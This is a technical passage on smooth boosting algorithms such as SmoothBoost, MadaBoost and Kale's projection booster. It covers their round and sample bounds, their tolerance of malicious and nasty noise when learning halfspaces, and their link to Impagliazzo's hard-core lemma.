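For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 2/(0.01 · 0.01 · 0.949), or about 21,000 rounds. AdaBoost needs at most ln(100)/(2 · 0.01), or about 231 rounds, to reach a training error of 1% or less, if the weak learner keeps its advantage on AdaBoost's much more uneven weights.

The gap comes from how the two proofs measure progress. In AdaBoost's proof, each round multiplies the error bound by a factor below 1, so reducing the error tenfold takes only a fixed number of extra rounds. SmoothBoost's proof starts from a fixed total, about 21 per example when γ = 0.1, and each round uses up at least γκ per example. For κ = 0.01 that minimum is 0.001, so the total could last up to 21,000 rounds. As Izdebski and de Wolf put it, SmoothBoost's training error falls in proportion to 1/(Tγ²), while AdaBoost's falls exponentially.

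An actual run may be much shorter. On clean data, with κ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and classifiers whose mistakes are spread evenly over the examples, SmoothBoost would stop after about 570 rounds. Even if every classifier were perfect, it would need 92 rounds to bring the raw weights down far enough, while AdaBoost would need only one. Setting θ = 0 gives up the margin guarantee but lowers the bound a little. Servedio notes that it becomes roughly 4/(3κγ²), which is about 13,000 rounds in this example.

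The number of rounds also affects the total running time and the amount of training data needed. Some weak learners need randomly drawn examples instead of a list of weights. SmoothBoost can supply these by picking an example uniformly at random and keeping it with probability Mₜ(j). Since the raw weights average at least κ, this takes at most 1/κ attempts per example on average, or 100 when κ = 0.01. Under the standard analysis, a vote with more classifiers also needs more training data. *QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the total running times on this basis. For a fixed weak learner, and ignoring logarithms, SmoothBoost's bound grows as 1/ε⁴ and AdaBoost's as 1/ε². The paper also lists a later smooth booster, by Satyen Kale, that caps the weights but needs no more rounds than AdaBoost, up to a constant factor.

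A weak learner that sometimes fails is more likely to fail at least once when boosting runs for more rounds. If the chance of any failure in 21,000 rounds is to stay below 1%, each call must fail with probability no more than about one in two million. This is practical if the weak learner's running time grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, as Blanc and colleagues assume in their general version of the result.

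### Accuracy against tolerable noise

In Servedio's illustration, a cap of 10/m means κ = 0.1, so the final vote may still misclassify almost a tenth of the training sample. If the user wants a training error below 1%, κ must be 0.01 and the cap rises to 100/m. The corrupted examples, which make up 1% of the sample, could then hold all of the weight.

Let η₀ be the largest corrupted share that the weak learner withstands. SmoothBoost is safe as long as η ≤ κη₀. The table applies this condition to a weak learner with γ = 0.1 and η₀ = 10%. The last two columns give the theoretical bounds on the number of rounds.

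| Training error allowed (κ) | Cap, as a multiple of the equal share | Corruption tolerated | SmoothBoost | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 2,100 | 116 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% | 21,000 | 231 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 211,000 | 346 |

Reducing SmoothBoost's training error tenfold cuts the noise it can tolerate by a factor of ten and requires ten times as many rounds. SmoothBoost guarantees zero training error only when κ = 1/m. The cap is then 1/(κm) = 1, so a single example can hold all the weight. Izdebski and de Wolf state that this guarantee takes on the order of m/γ² rounds.

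A full guarantee has to cover fresh points as well, so it needs some room for error. Servedio sets κ = ε/4. At least half the sample is almost certain to be clean, so the vote misses the margin on at most a fraction ε/2 of the clean examples. The other ε/2 covers the difference between the sample and fresh data. Allowing for twice the expected number of corrupted examples, the noise rate can then be as high as

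η = εη₀/8.

For a target error of 10% and η₀ = 10%, that is one corrupted example in 800. Without these allowances, the figure could be the 1% in the illustration.

Blanc and colleagues state the trade-off in general form and describe it as implicit in Servedio's paper. If an efficient weak learner withstands malicious noise at rate η₀, then some efficient algorithm reaches error ε under malicious noise at a rate of order εη₀. They also extend the result to nasty noise at a rate of the same order, and the weak learner still only has to withstand malicious noise.

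For many classes, the factor ε in this rate is unavoidable. Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies to any algorithm and is also roughly proportional to ε, so asking for more accuracy means tolerating less noise. SmoothBoost's rate is lower than that limit by the factor η₀ and some constants. For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9%, far above one in 800. A weak learner that withstood more corruption would narrow the gap. A tighter cap could help only by a constant factor, because Servedio uses the same limit to prove that no booster with comparable guarantees can cap the weights much more tightly.

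### What the cap does not do

SmoothBoost does not identify corrupted examples. A high raw weight shows only that the classifiers' predictions often differ from an example's label, which also happens with clean examples that are hard to classify. Suppose the sample has 1,000 examples, ten of them corrupted, and κ = 0.1. As many as 99 examples may end with a raw weight of 1, in which case at least 89 of them are clean. Deleting all 99 would remove many of the examples that are most useful for locating the true boundary.

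SmoothBoost also doesn't remove corrupted examples. If the classifiers keep missing one, it stays at full raw weight in every round, and its share of the total weight never falls below the equal share it started with. Removing such examples takes a separate procedure. To learn linear rules, Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) combine smooth boosting with a procedure that repeatedly removes outliers. It finds them with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the directions in which the data varies most.

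The cap also cannot make up for a weak learner that fails at low noise. In a sample of ten, a single planted email ruined the rule that compares average numbers of links. The same can happen in a sample of 1,000 emails, half of them spam, if the adversary replaces one legitimate email with one that has a million links and is still labeled legitimate. The rule then labels every real email as spam, so its error on the sample is 49.9% and it has almost no advantage. This happens in the first round, when all the weights are equal, so no choice of κ can prevent it.

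*Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell, 2020) describes smooth boosting as a way to convert a weak learner into a strong learner that tolerates noise, but the weak learner must already tolerate noise itself.

The cap makes the weak learner's job easier in one respect, because the learner only has to handle smooth distributions. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues note in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (2024) that for some classes the only known weak learners need this restriction. Their example is DNF formulas, which are true when all the conditions in at least one of several lists hold.

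Servedio's own noise-tolerant weak learner for linear rules also works by averaging, but the analysis assumes that every point, including the adversary's, lies within a fixed distance of the origin. This limits how far one planted example can move the average.

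## Learning a linear rule from maliciously corrupted examples

Servedio built SmoothBoost to learn linear rules from maliciously corrupted data. A linear rule, or halfspace, labels a point x by the sign of a weighted sum of its n features. The label is sign(u·x), where u is the unknown list of weights and u·x = u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ. The boundary between the two labels is the flat surface where u·x = 0.

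All points, including the adversary's, have length at most R. A learner that knows R can enforce this by discarding longer points, since none of them can be clean. Each clean point x also satisfies |u·x| ≥ ξ, which keeps it off the decision boundary. Corrupted points may lie anywhere within radius R, even on that boundary.

The results depend on these quantities only through the ratio μ = ξ/(R‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The ratio is the smallest distance a clean point can have from the boundary, as a fraction of R. Many papers call μ the margin, but it is a property of the data, unlike the margin of a vote, which depends on the classifier. The main example below uses μ = 0.1.

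### Averaging as a weak learner

The weak learner multiplies each point by its label and takes the weighted average:

z = Σ D(j) yⱼxⱼ.

Multiplying each point by its label reflects the clean negative points through the origin, so all the clean points end up on the positive side of the boundary. Their average therefore points roughly in the direction of u. The weak learner returns the score h(x) = z·x/(R‖z‖), which lies between −1 and +1.

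The advantage of such a score is half the weighted average of yⱼh(xⱼ). Here that average equals z·z/(R‖z‖) = ‖z‖/R, so the advantage is ‖z‖/(2R), and the proof only needs a lower bound on ‖z‖. Because z is at least as long as its component in the direction of u, a lower bound on z·u is enough.

Each clean example adds at least its weight times ξ to z·u. Each corrupted example subtracts at most its weight times R‖u‖. If the corrupted examples hold a share c of the weight, then

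z·u ≥ (1 − c)ξ − cR‖u‖.

Suppose c is at most ξ/(4R‖u‖) = μ/4. Since μ is at most 1, c is at most 1/4. The clean part is then at least 3ξ/4, and the corrupted part subtracts at most ξ/4, so at least ξ/2 remains. The advantage is therefore at least ξ/(4R‖u‖) = μ/4.

With μ = 0.1, the weak learner still has an advantage of at least 0.025 when corrupted examples carry up to 2.5% of the weight. The corrupted share is below twice the advantage, so the classifier also beats guessing on the clean examples. The limit is low because one corrupted example at distance R on the wrong side cancels ten clean examples of the same weight at the minimum distance. The lower bound on z·u reaches zero when the corrupted share is one eleventh, or about 9%.

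The harm a corrupted example can do is proportional to its weight times its length, so the guarantee needs a bound on both. SmoothBoost bounds the weight, and R bounds the length. Servedio had earlier combined the same weak learner with AdaBoost, which works on clean data but does not appear to tolerate malicious noise, because AdaBoost doesn't limit the weights. Limiting the weights alone is not enough either, as the planted email with a million links showed. R must also be at least the length of every clean point, so a single clean email with an unusually large number of links lowers μ and therefore the amount of noise the algorithm is guaranteed to tolerate.

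### The guarantee in numbers

SmoothBoost reaches error ε if the noise rate is at most εη₀/8, where η₀ is the corrupted share that the weak learner withstands. With η₀ = μ/4, the condition becomes

η ≤ εξ/(32R‖u‖).

For ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, this allows about 0.03% corruption, or one example in 3,200. The Kearns–Li ceiling is about 9%, nearly 300 times higher. A factor of ten in this gap comes from μ, and most of the rest comes from constants that keep the proof simple.

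In a sample of 51,000 examples, about 16 would be corrupted on average, and the chance that more than 32 are corrupted is below 1%. SmoothBoost runs with κ = ε/4 = 0.025, so no example weighs more than 40 times what it would under uniform weighting. Together, 32 corrupted examples therefore have at most 2.5% of the total weight, the most the weak learner can tolerate.

Every weak classifier is a linear score, so their average is also linear, and SmoothBoost outputs a single linear rule, which is simpler than most boosted votes. The margin guarantee then limits the error on fresh points. The required sample size is of order (R‖u‖/(ξε))², up to logarithmic factors, and depends only logarithmically on the number of features. In the example, this expression equals 10,000, but the constants in the proof raise the guaranteed sample size into the billions. The bound on the number of rounds is about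 130,000.

The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, has essentially the same guarantee. It goes through the examples one at a time and adds yx to its weights whenever it misclassifies one. On clean data it makes at most on the order of (R‖u‖/ξ)² mistakes, and each corrupted example causes at most on the order of R‖u‖/ξ more. A theorem by Peter Auer and Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi converts this mistake bound into a learning algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of order εξ/(R‖u‖) with a similar sample size. Boosting therefore did not improve on the Perceptron here, but it made the weak learner a separate part that later work could replace.

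### Other ways to measure length

The average above belongs to a family of weak learners with a parameter p between 2 and infinity. Servedio measures the length of a point x by its p-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and the length of u by its q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. At p = 2, both are ordinary length. At p = ∞, the length of x is the largest |xᵢ| and the length of u is the sum of all |uᵢ|.

After computing z, the weak learner raises the absolute value of each coordinate to the power p − 1, keeps its sign, and uses the results as feature weights. Larger values of p favor the features whose averages are largest in absolute value. As p goes to infinity, the top feature gets all the weight, or shares it with any features tied with it. The proof is the same as before, with Hölder's inequality bounding inner products by the product of the two norms, and the noise and sample bounds have the same form.

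The choice of p matters most when there are many features. Suppose each point has 10,000 features, all +1 or −1, and the label is the majority of three of them. Then u has three entries of 1, and ξ = 1. For p = 2, R is 100 and ‖u‖ is 1.73, so R‖u‖/ξ is 173. For p = ∞, R is 1 and ‖u‖ is 3, so the ratio is 3. With ε = 0.1, the noise condition allows 0.0018% corruption for p = 2 and 0.1% for p = ∞.

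The Perceptron corresponds to p = 2 and Winnow to p = ∞. Winnow multiplies its weights instead of adding to them, and it learns fast when only a few features matter. The comparison reverses if all 10,000 features matter equally and each point has one nonzero feature. The ratio is then 100 for p = 2 and 10,000 for p = ∞.

### Why the cap cannot be much tighter

A tighter cap would raise the tolerable noise rate. Servedio rules out a large improvement by showing that a booster with the same accuracy guarantee as SmoothBoost and a cap 64 times tighter would break the Kearns–Li limit. Leslie Valiant suggested this way of proving limits on boosters.

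The proof uses only four points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two possible rules. One rule labels each point by the sign of its first coordinate, and the other by the sign of its second. With p = ∞, R, ‖u‖ and ξ are all 1, so μ = 1. The weak learner then still has an advantage of 1/4 when the corrupted share is 25%.

If ε = 0.01 and the noise rate is 2ε, or 2%, then at most 4% of the examples in a large sample are corrupted. SmoothBoost's cap would be 400 times the equal share, so the hypothetical booster's cap is 6.25 times that share. The corrupted examples then have at most 4% × 6.25 = 25% of the weight, and the weak learner succeeds in every round, so the booster would learn the rule with error at most 1%.

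But no algorithm that outputs a fixed rule can do this. Suppose 2.04% of the clean points are (1, −1) and the rest are (1, 1). After the adversary corrupts 2% of the examples, clean copies of (1, −1) make up 2% of the sample. The adversary makes every corrupted example a copy of (1, −1) with the opposite label. The sample then looks the same whichever label of (1, −1) is correct, so whichever one the algorithm chooses, its error is 2.04% if the other is correct.

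A majority vote can misclassify every example in a set if the set's total weight is small enough under every allowed weighting. For boosters that output a majority vote, this gives a better constant than 64. With an advantage of 1/4, it rules out any cap more than four times tighter. Servedio's proof is more general because it applies however the booster combines its classifiers.

### Later algorithms for linear rules

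Since the cap leaves little to gain, later researchers changed the weak learner or the assumptions about the data. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) removes outliers before averaging. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) replaces the averaging with random linear rules. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) drops boosting and makes stronger assumptions. The table compares the noise rates, up to constant factors except in the last row.

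| Algorithm | Noise rate tolerated | Distance from the boundary | Distribution of clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servedio | εμ | at least μ | any |
| Klivans and colleagues | ε²/log(n/ε) | no condition | uniform on a ball |
| Klivans and colleagues | ε³/log²(n/ε) | no condition | isotropic log-concave |
| Long and Servedio | εμ√log(1/μ) | at least μ, with μ < 1/7 | any |
| Shen | 2⁻³² | at least of order log(1/ε)/√n | mixture of log-concave distributions |

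**Outlier removal.** Corrupted examples shift an average most when they all lie in the same direction, but this also makes the data unusually spread out in that direction. If the clean points come uniformly from an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, their average squared distance from the center along any one direction is about 1/n. Klivans and colleagues find the direction in which the whole sample of m examples has the largest average squared distance. If that average is above 10 log(m)/n, they delete every example whose squared distance in that direction is above the same threshold, and search again. Each pass deletes at least 4m log(m)/n corrupted examples and at most 6n log m clean ones. When m is much larger than n², nearly all the examples they delete are corrupted.

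Some corrupted examples remain after outlier removal, but they can shift the average only by about √(η log(m)/n). The clean average has length about 1/√n, so the final error is about √(η log m). Keeping this below ε gives the rate in the table. Averaging without outlier removal tolerates a noise rate of order ε/√n. The rate with outlier removal is much less sensitive to the number of features, but it falls faster as ε gets smaller.

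The isotropic log-concave distributions are a broader family that includes the standard Gaussian. They have mean zero, the same variance in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave, which makes distant points rare. Averaging may not give an accurate rule for these distributions, even on clean data, so Klivans and colleagues combine outlier removal and averaging into a weak learner and use it inside a smooth booster.

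The cap on the weights also ensures that reweighting raises the probability of any region by a factor of at most 1/ε, so distant clean points stay rare and the outlier test still works. The drawback is the extra factor of ε in the tolerated noise rate. The weak learner's advantage is also only of order ε²/(n log(n/ε)). The running time is polynomial, but the bound on the number of rounds is far too large for practical use. If the adversary can change only labels, outlier removal is unnecessary, and smooth boosting with plain averaging tolerates a noise rate of order ε³/log(1/ε).

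**Random linear rules.** Long and Servedio keep the 2003 assumptions and improve the rate slightly. Their weak learner draws about log(1/μ) linear rules at random, without using the data, and takes their majority vote. With probability about μ, all the random rules point less than 90 degrees from u. Each rule then classifies any given clean point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + μ/π, and the majority vote increases the μ/π edge by a factor of about √log(1/μ). The weak learner generates many such votes, tests them on examples drawn from the booster's weighting, and keeps the best one.

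Corrupted examples affect only the test, where each draw counts as one right or wrong answer regardless of the point's length. This weak learner therefore needs only the bound on weight. However, the gain of √log(1/μ) is small, about 1.5 for μ = 0.1 and 2.6 for μ = 0.001.

Long and Servedio also proved that no algorithm that picks a linear rule by minimizing a convex loss can achieve this improvement. Suppose ε = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and 1.6% of the examples are corrupted. All the clean points are positive: 20% lie at (0.01, 0) and 80% at (0, 1). The adversary puts half its examples at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), all with negative labels. When the first feature's weight is near zero, the clean points at (0.01, 0) push it up in proportion to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, and the corrupted points at (1, 0) push it down in proportion to 0.008. The weight ends up negative, so the classifier mislabels the clean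 points at (0.01, 0), an error rate of 20%. This happens for every decreasing convex loss, with or without the usual penalties on large weights, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in 1/μ.

Shen's algorithm tolerates a noise rate that does not shrink with ε or μ, but it requires stronger assumptions, namely a minimum distance from the boundary and a condition on the distribution. It first finds example weights that limit the spread of the data in every direction, then minimizes the weighted hinge loss, a convex loss that penalizes each example whose score falls short of a fixed margin.

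This is consistent with both the Kearns–Li limit and the result on convex losses. Those results rely on a rare clean point that the adversary can outweigh, such as (1, −1) in the four-point problem. Under Shen's assumptions, almost every clean point has many others at a similar distance from the boundary, so the adversary would have to outweigh them all.

However, the constant rate of 2⁻³² is only about one corrupted example in 4.3 billion, so Servedio's condition allows more noise unless εμ is below roughly one in 130 million. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) traces much of the problem to outlier removal that uses only variances. If the clean data already has small, distant clusters, an adversary can hide its points inside them without pushing the variance above the limit. A method that uses higher powers of the distances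 can detect more of these points but takes longer to run, and the tolerable rate still does not approach 1/2. These barriers apply only to this family of methods. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) studies a similar combination of assumptions for more than two classes, under nasty noise.

### From malicious to nasty noise

Servedio's result for linear rules extends easily to nasty noise. The bound on the corrupted examples' weight and the weak learner's proof both depend only on the number of corrupted examples, not on how the adversary chose them. The adversary also removes the clean examples it replaces, but there are at most about 2ηm of these, which is no more than εm/16. Even if the final rule misclassifies them all, the error stays within the proof's slack, so the same noise rate works.

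A general weak learner is harder to handle, because its guarantee may fail once an adversary can remove clean examples. Blanc and colleagues solve this problem for algorithms that work under every distribution. Smooth boosting produces a strong learner that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order εη₀, and they convert it into one that tolerates nasty noise.

They treat the nasty adversary as one that deletes a fraction η of the clean data and adds the same amount of its own. Malicious noise already covers the additions. The deletions only change the distribution of the clean points, and the algorithm has to work for the new distribution too, so its error there is at most ε. In the worst case it also misclassifies everything the adversary deleted, which makes its error on the original distribution at most ε(1 − η) + η. Blanc has since shown that no general conversion can improve on this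 bound. Because the boosted learner's noise rate is much smaller than ε, adjusting the constants offsets the extra η, and the final rate is still of order εη₀.

A nasty adversary also sees the whole sample before it acts. The learning algorithm counters this by collecting a much larger sample and training on a random part of it. A theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant implies that the adversary then gains almost nothing from seeing the data. The conversion is efficient in theory but impractical, because the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size. An algorithm that needed 1,000 examples would now need at least on the order of a trillion.

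The argument fails for an algorithm that works only under one fixed distribution, because deleting points changes that distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that this can make a large difference. In their example, each rule contains a secret key. The labels of some points encode the key with an error-correcting code, and the labels of the others look random to anyone without the key.

A malicious adversary can add a copy of a key point with the wrong label, but the correct copy remains. The algorithm can detect from the conflicting labels that the bit is unreliable and use the code to recover it. A nasty adversary can replace the correct copies. Because the code uses very few 1s, the adversary can turn them all into 0s and erase all information about the key. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm then reaches even 51% accuracy. This holds even when the nasty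 noise rate is lower, by any chosen factor, than a malicious noise rate that an efficient algorithm can withstand.

The conversion therefore does not carry over the noise rates of Klivans and colleagues, which hold only for uniform or log-concave data. Algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same point with both labels never changes their output, lose at most about a factor of two in the noise rate. Plain averaging ignores such pairs because the two copies contribute x and −x, which cancel, but outlier removal does not, because both copies add to the spread of the data. The cryptographic example is artificial, though, and linear rules are easier to learn. Shen cites efficient algorithms that tolerate nasty noise at a rate of order ε on Gaussian and isotropic log-concave data.

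## Other smooth boosters and what smoothness costs

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, SmoothBoost is guaranteed to finish within 21,000 rounds, and AdaBoost within 231. Most of that gap is avoidable. Other boosters with the same cap on example weights differ mainly in how fast they lower the weight of examples that the vote already classifies correctly. When the weak learner works only on smooth distributions, boosting still needs extra training data, and no reweighting rule can remove that need.

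### Impagliazzo's straight line

Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 construction came from complexity theory and was designed to find inputs on which a function is especially hard to compute. Klivans and Servedio showed in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (2003) that it is also a booster if all examples start with equal weight.

For each example, the algorithm tracks a lead, the number of correct predictions so far minus the number of wrong ones. The raw weight is 1 while the lead is zero or negative. Above zero, the weight falls by a fixed amount s for each point of lead until it reaches 0. Training stops once the raw weights average less than κ. The cap and the low training error then follow as they do for SmoothBoost.

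The number of rounds is of order 1/(κ²γ²), which is a million in the example above. The extra factor of 1/κ arises because the weight falls in a straight line as the lead grows. If an example's lead rises from 3 to 4 and then drops back to 3, the example weighs s more during the rise than during the fall, so the two don't cancel in the kind of proof Servedio used for SmoothBoost. These leftovers must stay smaller than the weak learner's contribution, which is 2γ times the average raw weight and can be as low as 2γκ. The slope s must therefore be of order γκ. At s = 0.001, an example needs 1,000 more correct predictions than wrong ones before its weight reaches zero. SmoothBoost's weights shrink by a constant factor per point of lead, so its leftovers shrink with them and the decline can be much steeper.

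### MadaBoost

MadaBoost, which Watanabe and Domingo presented in *MadaBoost: A Modification of AdaBoost* (2000), is AdaBoost with each example's raw weight capped at its starting value. AdaBoost's raw weight is e^(−margin), and MadaBoost uses the smaller of that and 1.

Suppose the weighted error is 0.4 in every round. Each mistake then multiplies e^(−margin) by 1.22, and each correct prediction divides it by 1.22. After ten mistakes in a row, AdaBoost's raw weight is 7.6 and MadaBoost's is still 1. MadaBoost's weight starts to fall only after ten correct predictions bring e^(−margin) back to 1.

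As in SmoothBoost, limiting the raw weights caps each example's share of the total weight at 1/(κm), as long as the vote still misclassifies at least κm examples.

Like AdaBoost, MadaBoost sets its vote weights from the errors it observes, so it doesn't need γ in advance. Its raw weights, like SmoothBoost's, can also serve as probabilities for drawing examples, so it can train on a stream of fresh data. AdaBoost's raw weights can't be used this way because they have no upper limit.

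Watanabe and Domingo proved a bound of order 1/(κγ²) rounds, the same as SmoothBoost's, but only for a variant of MadaBoost that updates the weights as if the advantage were about half its actual value. The proof also assumes that the advantage never increases from one round to the next. If it does, the booster can use the earlier, smaller value. In their experiments, the original MadaBoost boosted about as well as AdaBoost, so the bound probably overestimates the number of rounds needed.

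Hatano's *Smooth Boosting Using an Information-Based Criterion* (2006) removed the assumption about the advantage. Its algorithm, GiniBoost, gives each classifier separate vote weights for its positive and negative predictions, which helps when one kind is much more reliable than the other. GiniBoost needs on the order of 1/(κΔ) rounds, where Δ lies between γ² and γ. Hatano also describes MadaBoost as minimizing a loss that is exponential for correctly classified examples and linear for misclassified ones. This loss is convex, and Long and Servedio's 2010 result on random label flips covers MadaBoost despite its cap.

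### Projecting back under the cap

Klivans and Servedio had already brought the number of rounds down to order log(1/κ)/γ² by nesting one booster inside another, but their cap was looser by a logarithmic factor. Kale (2007), in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions*, reached the same number of rounds with a single booster and the full cap. Barak, Hardt and Kale developed the method further in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections* (2009). Each round has three steps:

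1. Run the weak learner on the current weights.
2. Multiply the weight of every correctly classified example by 1 − γ, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Replace the result with the nearest smooth distribution.

The final classifier is a plain majority vote. "Nearest" refers to relative entropy, Σ p(j) ln(p(j)/q(j)), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. Step 3 is a Bregman projection and is easy to compute. The booster multiplies all the weights by a common factor and clips any that exceed the cap, choosing the factor so that all the weights sum to 1 after clipping.

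The table shows a projection of five weights with a cap of 0.30, which corresponds to κ = 2/3.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the projection | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Clipped at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Multiplied by 1.4, then clipped | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.168 | 0.112 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Multiplied by 1.6, then clipped | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.128 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

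Clipping alone leaves 0.20 of the weight unassigned. Multiplying the weights of the other examples by 1.4 would restore the total, but it would push the second example over the cap. Clipping the second example too and multiplying the remaining three weights by 1.6 gives the right total and preserves the relative sizes of those three. Kale's simplest method sorts the weights to find how many to clip, which takes on the order of m log m steps.

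To see why this booster needs so few rounds, suppose the final vote misclassifies a set E of at least κm examples. A correct prediction lowers an example's log weight by at most γ(1 + γ), for γ up to 1/2. Each example in E is predicted correctly in at most half the rounds, so these updates lower the average log weight over E by at most γ(1 + γ)/2 per round on average. In each round, correctly classified examples hold at least 1/2 + γ of the weight, so the total drops to at most 1 − γ(1/2 + γ), and the rescaling in step 2 raises every log weight by at least γ(1/2 + γ). The average log weight over E therefore rises by at least γ²/2 per round on average.

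The log weights start at ln(1/m), and their average over E can't exceed ln(1/(κm)), so that average can rise by at most ln(1/κ). After more than 2 ln(1/κ)/γ² rounds, no such set E can exist. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this bound is about 920 rounds.

The argument still holds if the projection clips examples in E, because the projection can't lower the average log weight over E. Lev Bregman proved in 1967 that moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance from any point in that set. Equal weights on E are in the set here, because they form a smooth distribution. In the table, E would have at least four examples, and the product of the four heaviest weights rises from 0.0012 to 0.0022. The product of the two heaviest falls from 0.125 to 0.09, but two mistakes in five are within the error that κ = 2/3 allows.

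Kale also gives a version with a margin guarantee nearly identical to SmoothBoost's. It takes 8 ln(1/κ)/γ² rounds, or about 3,700 here, compared with 21,000 for SmoothBoost. The cap is the same, so this version can replace SmoothBoost for learning from maliciously corrupted data. The table compares the boosters for γ = 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

| Booster | Order of the number of rounds | κ = 0.01 | κ = 0.001 | Needs γ in advance |
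|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo's construction | 1/(κ²γ²) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | yes |
| SmoothBoost | 1/(κγ²) | 10,000 | 100,000 | yes |
| MadaBoost (cautious variant) | 1/(κγ²) | 10,000 | 100,000 | no |
| Boosting with projections | log(1/κ)/γ² | 460 | 690 | yes |
| AdaBoost (no cap) | log(1/κ)/γ² | 460 | 690 | no |

In 2006, Hatano described it as an open problem whether a single booster could achieve the best possible cap, match AdaBoost's number of rounds and work without knowing γ. Kale's booster does the first two.

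### The hard-core theorem

Impagliazzo's original question was about functions that are slightly hard to compute. Suppose a function f assigns + or − to every string of n bits, and every circuit with at most s logic gates gets f wrong on at least 1% of the inputs. Different circuits may fail on different inputs, but the hard-core theorem shows that there is one fixed set, containing about 1% of all inputs, on which every circuit below some smaller size s′ does barely better than a coin flip.

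The proof is by contradiction and uses a smooth booster. Suppose there is no such set. Then for every smooth distribution over the inputs, some circuit of size s′ has advantage γ, since otherwise choosing inputs at random in proportion to their weights would produce a hard set. The booster takes all 2ⁿ inputs as its training sample and these circuits as its weak classifiers. The circuits only need to exist, so the time it would take to find them doesn't matter. With κ = 0.01, the booster's majority vote gets fewer than 1% of the inputs wrong after T rounds. This vote is itself a circuit with roughly T · s′ gates, which contradicts the assumption about f if that size is less than s.

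Without the cap, the hard distribution could concentrate on a handful of inputs, which would make the theorem nearly useless. The number of rounds, T, matters because s′ is about s/T. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, Impagliazzo's construction gives a hard set only for circuits of size about s/1,000,000. The bound from Barak and colleagues, which allows for approximate projections, raises that size to about s/1,800.

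In their 2024 paper on smooth boosting, Blanc and colleagues showed that for some functions a loss in circuit size of order γ² is unavoidable. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, gave a much shorter argument that covers a wider range of γ. Kumar labels each setting of the first k bits by a coin flip and ignores the remaining bits. Getting most of this random table right takes a large circuit. A smaller circuit can still gain a small advantage by dividing the table into blocks of about 1/γ² entries and answering with the more common label in each block. By chance, that label is usually ahead by a margin of order γ. The smaller circuit needs only one answer per block, so its size is about γ² times that of the large circuit.

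An uneven weighting of the inputs could balance the two labels within every block. Kumar avoids this by first flipping labels according to a simple pseudorandom pattern, which unbalances enough of the blocks. How the unavoidable loss depends on κ is still an open question.

### The price in data

Suppose a weak learner needs m₀ examples to reach advantage γ. Existing smooth boosters turn it into an accurate learner that uses on the order of m₀/γ² examples. The main result of Blanc and colleagues is that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, on a class of rules they constructed, even though a weak learner succeeds on that class with m₀ examples under every smooth distribution. If a weak learner succeeds with m₀ examples under every distribution, smooth or not, on the order of m₀/γ examples are enough. For m₀ = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, m₀/γ² is 100,000 and m₀/γ is 10,000.

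To see why the smaller figure holds, suppose a class contains rules that label some set of d points in every possible way. Under equal weights on those points, a learner that has seen m₀ of them can only guess the rest, so its advantage is at most m₀/(2d). An advantage of γ therefore requires d to be at most m₀/(2γ), and by a standard result, order d examples are enough to learn such a class. The argument fails when the weak learner only has to handle smooth distributions, because the d points may be a tiny part of the whole domain and a smooth distribution can't concentrate on them.

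The hard class is built around this gap. In one concrete version, each example has 101 blocks of ten bits. Every block has its own secret table, which assigns + to half of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings and − to the other half. The example's label is the majority sign among the 101 table entries for its blocks.

To predict 99% of labels correctly, a learner must learn a large part of the roughly 103,000 entries in the tables. Each example's label provides only one bit of information, so the learner needs on the order of 103,000 examples.

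About 1,000 examples are enough for the weak learner. It copies each example's label into all 101 tables, at the positions given by the example's blocks. When the inputs are uniformly random, the majority of 101 entries matches any one of them about 54% of the time, so each copied entry is slightly more likely to be correct than a random guess. The majority of the copied entries predicts new labels with an advantage of order 1/√101, or about 0.1 up to a constant factor.

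An uneven smooth distribution can make the labels misleading for some tables and link the errors in different tables. Blanc and colleagues show that the copied entries remain informative on average, but their majority may not be informative. Their learner therefore compares the number of positive entries with a randomly chosen threshold instead of always using half, which loses a logarithmic factor.

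The result assumes clean labels, a fixed κ and tables with no structure. Real data rarely meets these conditions, so the proof doesn't imply that a smooth booster needs ten times as much data on ordinary problems. It also gives little reason to prefer AdaBoost, because the m₀/γ figure comes from an algorithm that may take impractically long to run, and every known efficient booster with unrestricted weights also needs order m₀/γ² examples. Whether an efficient one can do better is an open problem.

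### Private and quantum versions

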